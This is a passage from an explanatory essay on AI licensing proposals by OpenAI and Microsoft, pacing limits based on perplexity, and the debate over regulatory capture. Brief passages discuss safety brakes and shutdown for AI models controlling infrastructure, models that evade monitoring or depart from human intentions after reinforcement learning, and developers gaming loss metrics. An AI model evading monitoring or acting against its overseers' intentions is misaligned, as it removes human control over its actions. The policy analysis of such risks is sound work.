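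The third point, rules for each layer of the technology, contained the licensing plan. Under the fourth, on openness, Microsoft would publish a yearly report on how it manages AI. It also supported a public registry of high-risk systems, labels on AI-generated video and audio, and a national pool of computing power for academic researchers, who could not afford to study the largest models. The fifth, which would impose no duties, was a call for partnerships between governments, companies and nonprofits, modeled on joint work against online terrorist content and Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine.

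### What each layer would have to do

Smith divided the duties among businesses that use AI, developers that train models, and operators of the data centers where models run.

Most of the law governing AI applications already existed. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision. Existing regulators would enforce such laws, but they would need more AI experts. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would have to judge the use of AI in clinical trials.

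Developers of "highly capable" foundation models would need a license to develop or deploy them. Smith envisaged these requirements:

- notify the regulator before a large training run
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities
- have internal and external experts test it extensively before release
- pass several checkpoints along the way
- limit deployment according to the risk, and monitor the model after release

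The advance notice addresses a problem with Altman's plan, which is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator that knows about a training run can at least follow the model through the checkpoints. But neither Smith nor Altman said what result would count as a pass.

Data center operators would need a separate license, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly compliance with export controls. Smith borrowed banking's "Know Your Customer" rule, under which banks verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Developers would have to use a licensed data center, and in sensitive cases the operator would have to know who was using the model. Operators might also report any computation large enough to be a major training run. This is the most useful enforcement idea in the blueprint because it could expose a developer who had never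 applied for a license.

A new government agency would license models and oversee the system. Smith proposed starting with a compute threshold and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order". He shared Altman's view of the two measures but, unlike Altman, specified which to use first.

To see how the layers would fit together, suppose a utility wants a highly capable model to balance electricity supply and demand in one region, with the power to switch lines and disconnect customers in an emergency. The government would probably class this as high-risk, because the system acts on a large network, controls physical equipment, works partly on its own and could cause widespread harm. A chatbot that answers the utility's billing questions would not qualify.

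The developer would need a license to train the model and permission to deploy it for this kind of use. The data center would need its own license and a way to cut the model off. The utility would have to obey existing electricity law, test the whole system under its own grid's conditions, and show that its staff could take control at any time.

If a faulty sensor leads the model to disconnect a city during a heat wave, the brake in the utility's software should detect the unintended behavior and hand control to the staff. If that brake fails, the data center operator can shut the model off. Unlike an elevator, which is safe when stopped, a grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so shutting off its controller can cause the blackout that the brake was meant to prevent. The brake therefore needs a second controller ready to take over, either conventional software or trained staff.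 Smith asked for resilience and for people who can use the brake quickly, but did not discuss this case.

The utility might instead use a small model built only for grids. Nobody would then need a license to develop the model, but the brakes and the licensed data center would still be required, because those rules depend on how the model is used. Microsoft's plan therefore covered a danger that OpenAI's threshold would have missed.

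### Where the companies disagreed

| | OpenAI, May 22 | Microsoft, May 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Existential risk from superintelligence | Misuse or loss of control of highly capable models, and failures in critical infrastructure |
| Threshold | Capability, or resources such as computation | Computation at first, then capability; for safety brakes, the use |
| Regulator | Eventually an international authority | A new national agency, with existing agencies for applications |
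| Reach | The few projects above the threshold | Developers, data centers and businesses that use AI |
| Models of 2023 | Exempt | Mostly exempt, with GPT-4 unclear |

The two plans are compatible, since OpenAI also expected countries to act before an international authority existed, and Smith wanted licensing to provide a basis for cooperation between countries. When Representative Ritchie Torres asked him how to regulate without losing ground to China, Smith recommended working with other nations to build a global framework, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*. But his examples of partners were mostly allies, while OpenAI's authority would have to include rivals to be effective.

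The status of GPT-4 is less clear under Microsoft's plan. Smith cited GPT-4 as an example of the new class of highly capable models, but he also wrote that the aim was not to regulate the range of existing models. This ambiguity was important because Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine.

Google disagreed with OpenAI and Microsoft about who should regulate AI. In a June 2023 filing to the Commerce Department, it opposed a single "Department of AI" and preferred that a central body such as NIST advise the agencies that already oversaw particular industries. IBM had taken a similar position at the Senate hearing. In May, Google had urged governments to have those existing agencies update their rules for AI, and Smith quoted that advice with approval in his discussion of applications. Google and Microsoft therefore agreed that existing agencies should oversee applications, such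 as a bank's use of AI to grant mortgages, but Smith wanted a new agency to regulate the underlying models.

Google's approach would use existing expertise and avoid a long wait for a new agency. But because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any single industry, no existing regulator would be responsible for examining it before release. Hirono had found the same weakness in regulating AI by its use.

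### The limit on capability growth in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki returned to OpenAI's idea of limiting the growth of capability. Pachocki published the company's figures for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. To measure perplexity, the model is given a test text and assigns a probability *p* to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of −log *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

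Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Each increase would require proof of adequate safeguards. This is a better rule than the yearly growth limit proposed in 2023, which would have let capability keep growing even if safety research had stalled.

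But the enforcement is weaker. In 2023 OpenAI wanted a new organization to back the agreement. Constantin noted that the new post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI has not given up on binding rules, though. Pachocki had argued in September that voluntary commitments should become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

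Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

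Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress outside pretraining. Kaplan wanted to add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which measures to add and how much weight to give perplexity.

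The AI Futures Project, an outside research group that forecasts AI development, reached a similar verdict. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) supported a limit on perplexity as a start, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They gave an extreme example of how easy cheating could be. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but they would need access to the training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

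Larsen and colleagues also identified a problem that would have affected the yearly limit proposed in 2023. While a limit is in force, researchers keep finding better methods that their companies cannot yet fully use. If the limit is later relaxed, or one company breaks it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. The group still thought the delay was worthwhile because it gives safety researchers more time, but they wanted limits on the unused methods as well.

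On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore reported. He also postponed pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Two weeks is very little time to find a subtle fault, but the rule sets a number, which OpenAI's proposal does not, and Anthropic adopted it without waiting for its competitors to agree.

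OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because a cautious lab otherwise falls behind, and it says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Governments could remove that disadvantage without waiting for the labs to agree. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down, beginning with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models used only internally. Such an order would not bind developers in China, so it would leave the gap that OpenAI in 2023 wanted an international authority to fill.

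## Were the companies seeking rules that would protect them?

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves, and both offered to work with governments on them. Critics saw an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the firms it should control, often by shutting out competitors. This charge claims both that the rules would have protected the companies and that the companies wanted them for that reason. Rules can protect leading firms even if nobody intended it.

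### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he did not use that phrase. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people in ways that no firm can, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitute products or keep out new firms. Stigler expected a strong industry to choose control over new entrants rather than cash subsidies, because every newcomer would claim a share of the money.

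Several of his examples were licensing systems. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although they carried far more freight. Voters seldom stop such schemes, because each voter loses too little to study the matter, while the firms gain enough to pay for lobbying and campaigns.

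Stigler also described forces that limit what an industry can get. Organized customers resist. For example, states with more livestock per rural resident were slower to license veterinarians. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Both limits apply to AI. Large businesses buy it and can organize against a rule that raises its price, and politicians of both parties like to protect startups.

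An essay in ProMarket criticizes Stigler for claiming too much with the words "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version of Stigler's claim by the economist Sam Peltzman. Rules that improve safety can still hurt small competitors, as when the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. An AI license could likewise make the public safer and protect OpenAI at the same time. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, therefore uses a stricter test, under which industry influence counts as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest.

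AI regulation is easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few firms and the gap between what companies and regulators know. Officials who recognize that they know too little ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that this can happen without corruption. It also warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, so AI's opponents could put pressure on a regulator too.

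### What a threshold changes

A hypothetical example shows why a company's size matters. Suppose a license costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, however large the model, and the law may exempt any training run that costs less than $50 million.

| Cost of the training run | Added by the license, no exemption | Added by the license, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 250% | 0% |
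| $50 million | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Without the exemption, the license would ruin the developer of the $2 million model and barely affect the company spending $100 million. The exemption removes the cost for the small developer and gives it a slight advantage. The burden is then proportionally heaviest for a company that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders. A 10 percent surcharge is unlikely to stop such a company, but a delay might. If the agency took six months to decide, a startup spending $5 million a month would use up $30 million while it waited. An established company could support itself by selling its existing models.

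Whoever sets the threshold can also decide which companies face competition. A compute threshold is a number of operations, which get cheaper over time. If the price of a run at the threshold fell from $50 million to $10 million, the same license would add 50 percent to the cost instead of 10 percent. Raising the threshold would then be fairer to small firms. But better algorithms make a given amount of computation more dangerous, which is why Altman expected the threshold to be lowered. An agency would have to choose between fairness and safety, with advice from companies that stand to gain from one choice or the other.

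The tests could also protect established companies. A company that already runs a test can comply at almost no extra cost if the agency adopts it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may for this reason want to turn their existing practices into law, which would force competitors to match them. Microsoft's plan would also have made developers depend on licensed data centers, and Microsoft was one of the largest data center operators. But neither company asked for a limit on the number of licenses, which would have been much closer to the airline system that Stigler described.

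### The senators' doubts

Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favored a new agency, asked the witnesses on May 16 what dangers it would bring. Altman said that heavy rules might let China overtake American companies and might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus agreed and added the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency appears to act but does nothing except "keep out the little players".

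Altman himself described the main danger of his proposal and offered the threshold as a remedy, which counts somewhat in his favor. But the threshold mostly protects firms too small to threaten OpenAI, and does less for a company approaching the frontier.

Senator Booker worried that a few corporations would control AI, with or without regulation. Altman replied that only a small number could afford to train frontier models, which he considered a benefit because the government would have fewer developers to watch. He thought access would still be wide because many businesses built products on OpenAI's models. But those businesses are customers who depend on OpenAI's prices and terms, so they are a poor substitute for competing developers.

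Hawley doubted that an agency would help at all, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company responsible, including through class actions. Altman thought that people could already sue, but welcomed clearer laws. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

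Lawsuits have one clear advantage over licenses, because an industry can win over a single agency much more easily than hundreds of judges and juries. But a lawsuit usually requires an identifiable victim and proof of who caused the harm, and it comes after the harm is done. Lawsuits would work better against bad medical advice than against the catastrophes Altman wanted licenses to prevent. They can also favor large firms, which can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a startup.

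Blumenthal worried about under-resourced agencies, and he also warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and exclude responsible newcomers. He thought government regulation had failed five times for every success. The Senate Judiciary Committee's published record shows that the senators who liked licensing had heard the argument about regulatory capture before they drafted anything.

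They also had a letter from Emad Mostaque, chief executive of a competitor, Stability AI (2023), which released models that anyone could use and adapt. He wrote that open models lower barriers to entry and that "overbroad rules" could eliminate open innovation, which his company's business depended on. Yet he accepted that extremely powerful models might need extra safeguards, such as security guidelines for their developers, and suggested that cloud companies report very large training runs. Smith proposed something similar twelve days later. Mostaque's support for such a rule makes it hard to dismiss as a way to keep rivals out.

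### Critics who feared too much regulation

Adam Thierer, then at the free-market R Street Institute, and Neil Chilson argued in June 2023 against both AI licensing and an "FDA for algorithms", which they expected to slow innovation and favor established firms. The R Street Institute describes the mechanism as "raising their rivals' costs". It uses an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. In its account, campaigners who sincerely fear AI persuade lawmakers that it is dangerous, and industry experts then bend the rules toward their own interests. Altman's sincerity therefore would not rule out that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves.

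The venture capitalist Bill Gurley quoted Stigler in a September 2023 talk and called regulation "the friend of the incumbent". The next month Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain who invests in AI startups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies encouraged fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

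Within days of the hearing, Altman had answered the general charge on Twitter, writing that "regulatory capture is bad" and that governments should leave models below a capability threshold alone. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. LeCun and the other critics had interests too, since Gurley and Ng invested in startups and Meta gave away its Llama models. For this reason, Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of capture are sincere. Altman's answer deals well with the danger to small open projects, but not with the danger to Meta, which was training large open models. Meta could expect these to cross the threshold, and a license might then forbid their release.

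### Critics who feared weak regulation

Others feared that companies would use their influence to escape control. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even "open" AI depends on computing power and data that a few large companies hold. They also said companies were using claims about openness to fend off regulation. Their argument weakens the assumption, common among the first group of critics, that leaving open models unregulated would be enough to produce competition.

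Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, made both complaints in a statement for a Senate forum on AI. He feared that dominant companies would create "a playing field that first and foremost benefits themselves", but he still wanted binding rules, with no exemption for small or open-source developers. By that standard, Altman's proposed exemption was too generous.

The best evidence on which danger experts took more seriously comes from the study by Wei and colleagues. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They asked what outcomes would amount to capture and how companies were trying to influence policy.

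Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered the use of policy to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted it was happening. One said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training is a much larger barrier. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy.

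In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts asked about methods of influence cited agenda-setting, such as steering officials toward some risks and away from others. They cited direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in 9. Calls for licensing can also set the agenda, since a debate about future superintelligence leaves less time to discuss products already on sale.

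The researchers chose a small sample, partly by convenience, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews therefore show what informed outsiders believed, but cannot establish what the companies wanted. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. News coverage favors conflict and scandal, so the count is a better guide to the variety of methods than to how often companies use them.

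### Altman's financial interest

Kennedy asked Altman at the hearing whether he made a lot of money. Altman, under oath, said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." This was true only of shares he held directly. OpenAI later said on its website that he had an indirect interest through a small investment by a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had also once held a stake through a fund of the investment firm Sequoia.

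Altman described the remaining stake as insignificant to him, and it is too small to explain his policy. But the senators were judging his motives, and his answer left out a relevant fact. It also made OpenAI seem less commercial than it was. Marcus reminded the senators that OpenAI, founded to work free of financial pressure, had become largely beholden to Microsoft. Still, Marcus, who had no reason to flatter Altman, found his fear of AI plainly sincere.

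### What the companies did afterwards

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then oppose every rule. He sensed that this time the willingness to accept rules was genuine.

On May 24, 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with Europe's AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, but he did not withdraw his criticism of the law. The threat suggests that he wanted light rules on existing products, and it would make little sense as a way to exclude rivals. It was consistent with his testimony, in which he had asked the Senate to license future models and leave GPT-4 alone.

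In June 2023, Billy Perrigo of *Time* published documents under the headline *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper achieved. The paper, which OpenAI wrote eight months before Altman asked for licenses, is also consistent with a wish for light rules.

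California's SB 1047 was a much better test of the theory that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors. The 2024 bill used the same compute threshold as Biden's order and covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and submit to audits. The bill required no license, and it spared small firms, as Altman had wanted. OpenAI still opposed it in August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would drive talent out of California and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor, replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

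A company that mainly wanted to burden newcomers would have had good reason to support SB 1047. OpenAI's preference for federal law was consistent with its testimony, but Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice the company was choosing to have no binding rule. Anthropic, by contrast, told Newsom after winning amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

On May 8, 2025, Altman openly reversed his proposal of two years earlier for a license, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind because Chinese developers had caught up faster than many expected, and he may also have adapted to an administration that disliked regulation. The reversal does not fit easily with the simplest version of the capture theory, because OpenAI had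 more competitors in 2025 and so had more to gain from excluding them. But an American license could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its models, so licensing had also become less useful as protection.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, made the same charge against Anthropic. He accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

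The exemption addresses most of the complaint about startups. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over large rivals, since SB 53 made them publish safety policies of a kind Anthropic already had. But sincere concern is the better explanation of Anthropic's conduct, because the company had warned about catastrophic risks since its founding and lost goodwill in Washington by supporting state laws.

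Safety advocates made the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which *Politico* published on October 16, 2026. They called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. It would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

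Those terms would do little to keep out competitors, who could release a model unless the government won its case. They fit a company that wants the federal government to have some power over dangerous models but wants that power to be hard to use against its own. The burden of proof is the most serious weakness, because the government would depend on the developer it was trying to stop for much of its evidence.
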